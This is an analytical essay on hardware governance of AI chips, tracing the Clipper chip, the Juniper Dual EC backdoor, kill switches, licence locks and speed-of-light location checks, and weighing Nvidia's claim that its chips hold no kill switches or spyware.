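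In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone's base and handset and encrypted calls. The American government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a significant quantity of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993.

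Washington also used export law to favour Clipper. American companies needed a State Department licence to sell encryption products abroad, and the government made clear that it would not license strong encryption it couldn't break. Companies could freely export products with Clipper. The Chip Security Act would similarly use export rules to influence what goes into a product.

Clipper worked by key escrow, an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. Each chip had its own permanent "unit key", and two federal agencies were each to hold half of the information needed to reconstruct it. At the start of a call the two telephones agreed on a temporary session key, and the chip sent a packet of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The packet contained:

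- the chip's serial number, in 32 bits;
- the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key;
- a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other contents and the details of the session, which the receiving chip used to detect a wrong packet.

The chip then encrypted the whole packet with a "family key" common to all Clipper devices. Police authorized to wiretap would record the packet along with the call, decrypt it with the family key and read the serial number. They would give this number to the two agencies, combine the agencies' halves of the unit key, and use that key to recover the session key and then the conversation.

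The designers also had to stop people from using the strong cipher while leaving out the packet, so they made the receiving chip decrypt only after it got a packet that passed the checksum test. Matt Blaze's *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) showed how little protection this gave. Blaze worked at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories. The NSA had lent him a prototype of Tessera, a card that put a version of the same system into computers, and had agreed that he could publish his findings.

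Blaze used only the card's ordinary interface. He reasoned that the receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted session key, because it did not hold the sender's unit key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A sender could therefore try random strings on their own card until one passed, which would take about 65,000 trials on average. At roughly 38 milliseconds a trial, that came to 42 minutes on one card, or less than 45 seconds on 60 cards in parallel. The receiver's chip would then decrypt normally, but the police would find random bits in place of the serial number and session key.

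A method that takes 42 minutes is useless for a telephone call. AT&T also objected that users could reach the access field on Tessera but not on Clipper telephones, according to an article in EFF's archive. Blaze agreed that the method suited stored files and email better than calls, and he built a file-encryption program that used it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard, replied that the system met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary. NIST's (1994) reply was reasonable for telephones, but the same escrow system was also supposed to cover computers.

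A 32-bit or 64-bit checksum would have made the search impractical, but Blaze expected that the bigger packet would require re-engineering many components. He found other evasions harder to prevent. If both parties wanted to avoid the police, the sender could leave out the packet, and the receiver's chip could generate a valid one and load it instead.

A stranger could not read a message in any of these cases. Blaze says so, and adds that the techniques in some sense made users safer, because the access field could no longer be used as a way in. Reber writes that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. That is accurate if the malicious party is a user evading a wiretap, but the rest of his post is about hackers attacking the owner, and Blaze's finding is not evidence that they could.

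The finding suggests that a government will have trouble enforcing a function on people who hold the device and want to escape it. A smuggler with H100s is in that position, and has much more time to work on the problem than someone making a telephone call. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies the equivalent weak point in a location check. If someone extracts a chip's private key, other chips can pose as that chip, and its reported location becomes worthless. This would mainly harm BIS. Reber could have used Clipper to argue that mandated checks won't work, but that is a different objection from saying they are dangerous.

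His claim that Clipper concentrated risk and reduced users' confidence is better supported. In 2011, Blaze called the growing database of keys a very attractive target for eavesdroppers, though he did not claim that anyone broke into it. Critics at the time of Clipper asked why anyone should trust a cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. But Blaze also thought that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder design, partly because Clipper required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free. That reason doesn't apply to Nvidia, since an AI company can't replace an accelerator with free software.

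### The Juniper firewalls

The case of Dual EC, which Reber does not mention, fits his fear better. Dual EC is a method of generating random numbers that the NSA designed and NIST made a standard in 2006. Programs make encryption keys from random numbers. A generator stretches a small secret value, its state, into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the rest of the stream and the keys made from it.

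Dual EC uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator multiplies Q by its current state, s, and outputs most of one coordinate of the result, then multiplies P by s to get its next state. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply the point behind the output by d to get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which yields the next state. The output omits two bytes of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities to find that point.

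Whoever picks Q can pick d first and keep it secret, as Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out publicly in 2007. No one has shown a way to exploit the generator without knowing d, so it seems to have the "nobody but us" property. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015), a cryptography blog post, described Dual EC as far larger, slower and more complex than ordinary generators, and questioned why Juniper would have used it.

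Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls, in October 2008. It used its own Q and has never explained how it chose the point. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a shorter account by the researchers who reverse-engineered the software, describes two other changes in the same release. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through an older generator, which would have hidden it, but the counter for that step always started at its limit, so the older generator never ran. The release also lengthened a random value that the firewall sends when it sets up an encrypted connection, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to mount an attack. Each change could be innocent, and as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made all of them.

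In 2012 an intruder who could alter Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different point, and Juniper shipped the altered software in official releases until December 2015. The intruder, who presumably knew the matching d, could decrypt connections just by listening to them. No test of the output would have revealed the swap, because the numbers looked equally random before and after. To confirm the attack worked, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q, and decrypted connections from recordings of single sessions.

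In 2013, after press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents had strongly implied that the NSA engineered the flaw in Dual EC, Juniper wrongly told customers that they should be safe because its firewalls used Juniper's own Q and processed the output further. By then the firewalls contained the intruder's Q, and the further processing did not happen. The company may well have believed what it wrote. A maker can honestly deny a flaw in its own product and still be wrong if it doesn't know what is in the code.

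The intruder's identity is less certain. In 2021 Bloomberg, citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation, reported that APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had hijacked the algorithm. It also reported former employees' claim that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC. CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help* reported that the American government had published no assessment of who was responsible when a group of lawmakers pressed the NSA about the Juniper breach. The public doesn't know whether anyone ever held the d that matched Juniper's original Q. If the NSA planted the weakness and Bloomberg's sources are right, access intended for American agencies ended up serving Chinese hackers. The Star's *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021) reported that telecoms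 companies and US military agencies were among the customers potentially exposed.

Replacing Q replaced the key, so the intruder never had to steal or guess the original, and guarding it carefully would not have helped. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that access can be limited to the right people. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that without Dual EC already in place, an attacker would have had to make a series of invasive changes and run a greater risk of discovery.

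That argument is persuasive for silent decryption but less so for backdoors in general. The hidden login password that Juniper was shipping by April 2013 was also a small addition, and it went unnoticed for more than two years. An existing access mechanism makes a takeover easier and quieter, but leaving it out does not protect customers from someone who can edit the maker's code. For an H100, the equivalent danger would be someone altering Nvidia's firmware before the company signs it, because the chip would then accept the altered version as genuine.

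### Whether disclosure makes access safe

Supporters of location checks can accept nearly all of this argument and still say that it doesn't apply to their proposal. A mechanism that is written into law by Congress, documented by the maker and open to outside review is not secret. If it only sends a signed reply to a timed message, it also doesn't bypass any controls, because nobody gains access to the owner's data or programs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that this kind of check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids such features, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill does not require them.

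This is a strong reply, and the Clipper chip gives it some support. The government announced Clipper openly, and an outsider whom the NSA allowed to test a card found the flaw before any official application for the cards was in wide use. At Juniper, where customers could not read the code, the intruder's change stayed in place for more than three years.

Nvidia could answer that disclosure does not remove the additional places where an attacker can try to get in. A documented location check still needs code on the chip or server, a key to sign the replies, and a computer somewhere that collects them. A database with the locations of many thousands of accelerators would attract spies, much as the escrowed keys would have done. Juniper adopted Dual EC, a published standard, a year after the warning about it became public, so publicity did not protect its customers either. *Verifying International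 Agreements on AI* adds that most high-performance chips appear to have gone without some basic precautions, such as having leading outside experts attack the design, so disclosure does not guarantee outside review.

The strength of this argument depends on what the mechanism adds to the chip. An H100 already has a built-in secret, firmware that can produce signed replies, and a channel for updates, so a timed reply to a trusted server adds fairly little. The worry in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concerns much more ambitious checks, which would examine the code and data on a chip.

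Nvidia itself seems to have judged the risk acceptable. By December 2025 it had built an optional check that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, cites software experts who thought Nvidia could do this without compromising security. A year later Nvidia decided to make its tracking software compulsory for some foreign cloud providers.

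Nvidia can still distinguish software that it can patch within days from a function that a law fixes in hardware. This distinction is sound and is the best use of Reber's point about permanent flaws. It became more pressing on 3 December 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the final annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not yet passed the package. But if Nvidia argues for building the check in software, it is arguing about design, and it concedes that some checks are safe enough to build.

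The harm from a takeover also depends on what the mechanism can do. A thief who stole the key used for a chip's location replies could lie about where the chip is. If the same key also authorised commands, the thief could disable the chip.

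## Kill switches, licence locks and performance limits

A chip has a kill switch if someone other than its owner can give a command that stops it. Few real products are that simple. A chip can instead slow down, block only one kind of work, or stop because an outsider declined to renew a permission. Whether Nvidia's denial is accurate depends partly on which of these count as kill switches.

### What counts as a kill switch

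A feature is a kill switch if someone other than the owner can use it to disable the chip remotely. The harm it can do depends partly on whether the owner knows about it and whether anyone can undo the shutdown. A buyer who knows about the switch can keep spare machines from another supplier, and an hour's stoppage is much less serious than a permanent one.

Reber's wording is too generous to the maker because it might allow a kill switch that has been disclosed. The owner can't use a disabled chip, even if the manual clearly described the switch.

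Chips already shut themselves down in emergencies, such as when their sensors detect overheating, as Sharma (2026) describes in *'Kill switch'*, a column for India's Business Standard. This isn't a kill switch, because no outsider makes the decision. Sharma also warns that telemetry can be used to kill a chip remotely, but then explains that telemetry only supplies data, and that firmware or a management controller stops the chip. A chip that reports its temperature to its maker therefore has no kill switch unless the maker can also command something on the chip or in the server to stop it.

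An expiring licence is harder to classify. The chip holds a signed permission that runs out after a set time or amount of use, and it stops working unless the owner installs a new one. This requires no command or network connection, but the issuer can still disable the chip from another continent by not issuing a new licence, so it is a delayed kill switch. A data centre with 90 days left on its licence has that long to argue its case, move its work or find another supplier.

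Geofencing makes a chip stop or slow down outside permitted territory. If the maker fixes the boundary before the sale, the owner can avoid this by keeping the chip inside. If the maker can redraw the boundary later, it can disable a chip that has not moved.

| Feature | Who can trigger it | Does the owner know? | Remote? | Can anyone undo it? | Kill switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disabling command | Whoever holds the command key | Possibly not | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes |
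| Licence that expires unless renewed | The issuer, by refusing to renew | Usually | Yes, even without a network | Yes, with a new licence | Yes, if the whole chip depends on it |
| Geofencing | The owner, by moving the chip, or the maker, by changing the boundary | Usually | Only if the maker can change the boundary | Yes | Only if the maker can change the boundary |
| Built-in performance cap | Nobody after the sale | Usually | No | Rarely | No |

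The slower connections on the A800, Nvidia's early chip for China, are a cap of the last kind.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for gamers. Mining involved making enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and the rate of guessing is called the hash rate. In February, Nvidia announced in a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect the Ethereum algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. It launched a separate line of processors for miners at the same time. Bryan Del Rizzo, a company spokesman, said a secure handshake between the driver, the silicon and the card's firmware would keep people from removing the limiter.

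In March, about three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia released a test driver for developers that accidentally included internal code for switching off the mining limiter. On some set-ups, the card then mined at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. The handshake did not block the driver because its job was to check that the software came from Nvidia.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of several other cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Mining software developers gradually found ways to recover most of the lost speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limit through its drivers soon afterwards.

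The limiter was a performance cap, not a kill switch. It slowed only one kind of work, to about half speed. Nvidia announced it before the first sale and said that it would not limit cards it had already sold. Nvidia could not single out a particular owner's card and slow it down.

The mining limiter does weaken Reber's account of Nvidia's software, though, because it was neither optional nor under the user's control. Nvidia had written code that detected a lawful activity and slowed it against the owner's wishes, for commercial reasons. A function that detected and slowed the training of a large AI model would be the same kind of control, but it would be harder to write because training programs vary far more than one fixed mining algorithm.

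### Software licences and paid activation

Nvidia's virtual-GPU software comes closer to a kill switch. It divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines, or simulated computers, each of which needs a licence. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual machine without one runs normally for 20 minutes. After that the software caps its display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use Nvidia's CUDA software. After a day the cap falls to three frames a second and new CUDA programs won't start. Obtaining a licence removes the restrictions.

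The licence is a lease that the machine has to keep renewing, so whoever controls the supply of leases can remotely reduce the virtual GPU to near uselessness. This is a disclosed and reversible kill switch for the software but not for the chip, because the owner can remove the virtual-GPU software and run programs directly on the GPU without this licence. Customers can also run the licence server on their own premises, which protects them from a network failure but not from Nvidia declining to sell them another subscription. Reber's exception for optional software covers this product reasonably well, although a cloud company that had built its business on sharing GPUs between customers might be unable to do without the software.

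Intel has sold upgrades that unlock functions already built into its processors. In 2010 it tested a $50 code that unlocked extra cache memory and another performance feature on a low-cost Pentium. In 2023 it introduced Intel On Demand with its Xeon server processors. Some of these processors leave the factory with certain functions switched off, such as circuits that speed up data compression. A customer who pays receives a certificate, signed by Intel for that particular processor, and writes it into the processor's permanent memory. The processor checks the signature, and the function becomes available after a restart.

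This is not a kill switch either, because a customer who never pays for activation still has a processor that works as Intel advertised. But the components are nearly the same as those of the licence locks that researchers have proposed for AI chips: a signed permission tied to one chip, a place on the chip to store it, and circuits that stay off without it. If Intel made the basic functions depend on a certificate that expired, it would have a kill switch. So a buyer who wants to know whether a processor can be locked has to ask what it still does without a certificate, not just whether it has an activation system.

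### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The best-known report of a real kill switch in the chip industry concerns chipmaking machines. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Its largest customer for them is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's accelerators. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the report, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely, and the Dutch government had simulated an invasion to assess the risk.

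If the report is right, the feature can disable the whole machine remotely. It is a kill switch if ASML can use it without TSMC's agreement. If TSMC has to consent, it is closer to an emergency stop that ASML operates at TSMC's request, and TSMC would have its own reasons to want one. Both companies declined to comment, so the public doesn't know who controls the feature or whether a disabled machine could be restarted. TSMC presumably knows, which matters for its trust in ASML but makes no difference to an army that captures the factory.

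The machines also need frequent maintenance and updates from ASML, so the company could disable them, though more slowly, by withdrawing its engineers. Many complicated products have a weak kill switch of this sort, and no pledge about what the hardware contains would rule it out.

The Chinese regulators who summoned Nvidia in July 2025 described its technology for disabling chips remotely as mature, according to Fortune (2025). None of the Nvidia products described above fits that claim. The regulators may have taken published arguments that such a function was feasible as evidence that it existed. Sharma writes that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. That is decent evidence that nobody has used a kill switch on a large scale, since customers would notice dead servers, but much weaker evidence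 that none exists, since customers would not notice an unused one.

### The single point of failure and the parking brake

Reber's main technical objection is that kill switches "create single points of failure", meaning components whose failure brings down everything that depends on them. With a kill switch, a thief could steal the key that disables every chip, a faulty check could stop chips by mistake, or the organisation in control could make a bad decision or disappear.

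Key theft is a realistic worry. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole company data and demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limiter. The stolen data included certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software, which other criminals soon used to make malware look legitimate. Although these were not the keys that sign GPU firmware, the episode shows that Nvidia can lose signing secrets and that a restriction on owners can attract attackers who want it removed.

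Someone who stole the firmware key would still need owners to install the altered firmware. Reber's objection is strong against a remote disabling command, which would remove that step and could let a thief stop a great many chips at once.

The security objection to kill switches is weaker against expiring licences. A chip that only accepts permissions has no "stop" command for a thief to send. Someone who stole the issuer's key could forge licences to keep smuggled chips running, which would hurt the government that wanted the control but not honest owners. To disable those owners' chips, an attacker would have to block new licences until the old ones ran out. Long licences and a stock of spares would make that difficult, but they would also give smugglers more time. Both designs could still have a faulty check, a risk that testing can reduce but not remove.

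Neither design protects the owner from the organisation in control. The issuer can deliberately disable a chip by not renewing its licence, which is why governments might want the system. An owner in China or Malaysia would have good reason to see the American government as the single point of failure.

Car lenders have used a control much like the dealer's remote parking brake in Reber's comparison. In 2014 The New York Times reported that American lenders had fitted about two million cars with devices that let them stop the engine from starting when a borrower missed a payment. Borrowers had generally agreed to this in their loan contracts, but some told the newspaper that lenders had disabled their cars when they were only days behind, or had left them stranded in dangerous places.

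Courts and customers had evidently tolerated a disclosed switch in this case, an exception that Reber's "always a bad idea" leaves out. But the borrowers' complaints support his suspicion that whoever holds such a control will use it too readily. The brake could also be dangerous while the car is moving. A chip designer can reduce the equivalent risk by checking the licence only when the chip starts, but a server that never restarts could then run indefinitely.

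### Designs that try to meet the objections

Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that chips could enforce export rules through built-in mechanisms, including licences that owners would have to renew. They argued that such mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. Commercial chips already had much of the necessary technology, such as firmware that only the maker can sign, but the researchers thought it would need hardening to withstand owners trying to defeat it.

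In the same year, Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, described two mechanisms in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. With offline licensing, a chip needs an unexpired licence to work but never has to contact anyone. A "fixed set" limits fast communication to a small, unchanging group of chips, so that an owner cannot join thousands of them into a cluster for training a large model. Under the definition above, offline licensing is a kill switch, while a fixed set is a performance cap because nobody can tighten it after the sale.

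The most concrete plan for existing chips is James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024). A regulator signs a licence for a chip, and the owner loads it. The chip's firmware checks the signature, keeps a record of how much of the licence the chip has used, and disables the chip when nothing is left. This needs three security features on the chip:

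- firmware verification, so that the owner can't replace the checking code;
- rollback protection, so that the owner can't reinstall an older version without the check;
- secure permanent memory, so that the owner can't reset the record and reuse a licence.

Petrie concluded from public documents that the H100 appears to have all three, and estimated that chips with these features could support the system within a year through a firmware update. He accepted that someone with physical access could attack the hardware, but thought it would be expensive to do this reliably on thousands of chips. An owner who expects the lock can also refuse the update that contains it, so the design suits new chips much better than the ones smugglers already have.

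Requiring several organisations to approve a licence would reduce the power of any one of them, but how much depends on the number of signatures required. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* approvers, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 approvers can block one by refusing to sign. If all three of three approvers must sign, forgery is very hard, but a single government among them can shut off the chips by refusing. If two of three must sign, no approver can forge or block a licence alone. The choice of approvers matters as much as the number of signatures, since two American agencies and an American company would not reassure a buyer in Beijing.

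*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) went furthest towards open review. It proposed adding a separate processor that monitors the accelerator's use and can enforce rules on it, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Signed updates could change the rules. The design would be fully open source so that a foreign government could look for hidden functions. This would answer Reber's complaint about secrecy, but the buyer would still have to confirm that the chip matches the published design.

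*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that resists physical attacks by spreading thousands of small security blocks across the accelerator. Each block independently checks for authorisation and generates a random number that the licence must match, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat a large share of the blocks, whereas the firmware design has only one checking routine. This removes a single point of failure for the party enforcing the rule, but the owner gains little, because all the blocks can still withhold authorisation if no licence arrives.

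Commercial products already contain the components of a licence lock: signed firmware, a unique key in each H100, leased software licences and Intel's activation certificates. No maker is publicly known to sell an AI accelerator that needs a government's licence to run. The flexible guarantees and the embedded blocks are only designs, and Petrie's firmware lock is a proposal that relies on features Nvidia built for other purposes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites working prototypes on H100s, but these check a chip's location and cannot disable it.

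### Foster's planned licence bill

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which concerns the location of chips. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

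The word "connect" leaves open what an unlicensed chip could still do. The Israeli news site Ynet describes a valid licence as a condition for running the chip at all. If a chip without a licence were only kept off a network, its owner could still use it alone or perhaps within one server, and the rule would work more like the fixed set in the RAND paper. If the chip would not run, and the licence could lapse or the issuer could revoke it, the bill would mandate a kill switch. A single permanent licence at first use would be closer to Intel's activation system, except that the chip would not work at all until the licence arrived. Foster has not said publicly which of these he intends, who would issue the licences, or whether the rule would cover chips already in use.

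Foster has wanted such a lock since at least May 2025, when Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters that he aimed to verify where chips are and to keep them from starting up without a proper export licence. They noted that the start-up lock would be more technically complex. Foster said then that he had enough advice to begin asking chip makers how they would build it.

Foster's account of Nvidia's private position concerns chip tracking, which is easier to build than a licence lock. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association,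 to which Nvidia belongs, had called the location requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Even if Foster remembers the conversations accurately, they don't establish that Nvidia thinks it could build a secure licence lock or that it would agree to build one.

The Chip Security Act would not give the government such a lock. Ynet points out that a check based on signals from the chip reveals smuggling only afterwards and cannot disable the chip. Foster's new bill is meant to fill that gap. He expects the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed to create political pressure on companies to verify locations properly, but it is less clear whether that pressure will extend to a lock. Nvidia can run location software and still say, as it did in August 2025, that its chips have no kill switches, but it could not say that about a chip that stops working when the US government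 lets its licence expire.

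## Spyware, telemetry and location checks

Nvidia's denial of kill switches doesn't cover location checks, because a location check leaves the chip running. Its denial of spyware might cover them, but Reber never explained what he meant by "spyware." A chip that reports to its maker which country it is in could be spyware or ordinary monitoring, depending on what the owner knows and has agreed to.

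### What separates spyware from telemetry

Software is spyware if it sends out information without the user's knowledge and consent, whatever that information is. Chip temperatures are telemetry when a data-centre operator sets up a program to send them to its own engineers, but a hidden program that sent the same readings to a stranger would be spyware.

Knowledge and consent usually go together, but not always. An office worker may know that her employer records what she types and have agreed only because she needed the job. Most people would call that surveillance rather than spyware, because nobody deceived her. Reber set a higher standard when he defended Nvidia's own software as working with the user's knowledge and consent. By that standard, customers must agree to a feature as well as know about it.

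Operators need telemetry because one overheating chip or faulty connection can slow a job running on thousands of chips. Many use Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a program that publishes readings from each GPU for the operator's monitoring system to collect. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security company, reported that anyone could see these readings at just over 2,000 public internet addresses, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava found more than 12,000 GPUs this way, including 4,724 at addresses that appeared to be in China. Of those, 32 were B300s, a recent model that exporters need a licence to send there. The B300s' addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

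Operators had installed the exporter themselves and left it open to the internet, so it is not spyware. But its readings exposed the exact model and unique identifier of each GPU to outsiders. A chip maker's pledge against spyware does not protect customers from leaks in their own monitoring.

Telemetry is also weak evidence of where a chip is. Lava inferred the country from the internet address and warned that the hardware could be elsewhere, because an operator can route its traffic through another country. It also said the finding did not establish a breach of export controls. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was a "nonfactor".

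Location verification has to work even when the verifier doesn't trust the chip's owner. An owner can alter telemetry or send it through a machine abroad, so the check needs evidence that the owner can't fake.

### How a reply time limits distance

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed using the speed of light for this in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They thought timing more promising than the alternatives they considered, which included satellite positioning. Accelerators have no satellite receivers, and an owner could feed a receiver false signals anyway. A timing check works like this:

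1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

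The number is random, so the owner can't replay an old reply. A different machine next to the server can't answer for the chip either, because only that chip holds the key.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 3 ms, the signal spent at most 1.5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within about 300 km of the server. Part of the route could be a radio link, which carries signals faster than fibre, so a careful regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. This raises the limit to 450 km.

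The same arithmetic gives the fastest reply that a chip in each of these places could send to Singapore:

| Place | Distance from Singapore | Fastest reply through fibre | Fastest reply at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur | about 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Shenzhen | about 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
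| Beijing | about 4,500 km | 45 ms | 30 ms |

Real replies take longer, because cables don't run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. But a chip in Shenzhen could not reply in under about 17 ms by any route, and a valid reply in under 13 ms rules out Hainan and all of mainland China. A reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur could therefore take four times as long as it should through fibre and still show that the chip was outside China.

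The measured delay also includes the chip's signing time, which the server can't distinguish from travel time. A chip that needed 5 ms to sign would look up to 500 km further away than it was. Engineers can reduce this error by having the chip and the server agree on a secret beforehand, so that the timed reply needs only a quick calculation.

With several servers, each reply time limits the chip to a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. GeoComply and the American Security Fund explain this in a joint paper of February 2026, and suggest that the servers also time one another so that nobody can secretly move one. GeoComply sells location checks and the fund campaigns for the Chip Security Act, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat when they say a well-designed system would work, but their physics is sound. A smuggler who leaves a relay computer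 in Singapore gains nothing, because the relay cannot sign the reply itself. It has to pass the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which lengthens the reply time.

A smuggler needs the chip's key to defeat the timing check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists as an open question how well a chip's secure memory can protect that key from the chip's owner. It also lists how to protect the servers from attackers flooding them with traffic, which could make many properly located chips look absent at once.

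### Slow replies, silent chips and late discovery

A fast reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. The signal may have taken a detour or waited in a congested network, or the owner may have delayed the reply on purpose, for example to stop a server in Hong Kong from detecting that a chip is nearby in Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which reports tests of a timing check on rented GPUs, describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence" for this reason.

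Autumn Dorsey (2026) sees it as a strength that added delay can only enlarge the area where a chip might be. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, she argues that if the area became too large, the exporter would notice and have to alert the authorities. A large area is a good reason to investigate, but an honest owner's poor connection could produce the same result. If a million chips reported and one check in a hundred came back slow for innocent reasons, each round would raise 10,000 false alarms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats both the false-alarm rate and how to run such checks on millions of chips as unresolved.

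Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by making regular proof of location a condition of the export licence, as Grunewald and Fist recommended. An owner who couldn't produce a fast enough reply would have failed to meet the condition, and BIS would not have to prove where the chip went. The owner could then pay for a better connection or accept an inspection.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reports. Smugglers would unplug the chips they divert, but honest owners also have chips that don't report, such as those still in their boxes or in data centres cut off from the internet for security. A government ministry or a bank might have good reason to isolate its data centre this way. Under a strict rule, owners of isolated data centres would have to choose between their security and their licence, unless BIS accepted another kind of proof.

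Even a perfect location check would detect diversion only after it had happened. If chips report once a week, a smuggler can remove them just after a successful check and have them in China days before the next one is due. The regulator would see only that the chips had stopped reporting. Investigators would still know the week the chips disappeared and their last confirmed location, a large improvement on the present, but that information would not by itself recover the chips.

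### Tests on Nvidia's chips

Avellar and Grunewald describe the timing check that engineers have prototyped on the H100 as rudimentary. They write that a full system would need a firmware update to automate the replies securely and a network of trusted servers in or near the main data-centre hubs. Dorsey, who also cites the H100 demonstration, says the method can correctly identify the country a chip is in without hardware changes.

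The tests on rented GPUs used two other Nvidia models, the B200 and the much older V100. Customers who rent a GPU often can't reach its attestation function, so the researchers instead identified each chip by a fingerprint, the pattern of small differences in delay across its compute units. A substitute chip did not reproduce this pattern. Using the fingerprint and reply times, they located the B200 to within 79 km and the V100 to within 298 km. The V100 result was less precise because the nearest honest server was farther away. Either result would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait.

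*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* claims only that timing a GPU's replies can be used to estimate its location when the host cooperates, since an uncooperative host can slow the replies or stop sending them. The technique doesn't need a key held by Nvidia, so anyone who can run a program on a GPU and time its replies can use it. A chip maker could therefore truthfully say that its chips contain no tracking feature, but customers still could not assume that the chips are untraceable.

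The main study of costs comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and press reports date its findings to September 2026. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen concluded that timed replies and physical inspections were the two best methods, and that timed replies were better value for money. They recommended a timing system with a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because inspectors can visit sites that a timing check can't resolve, such as those with slow or silent chips.

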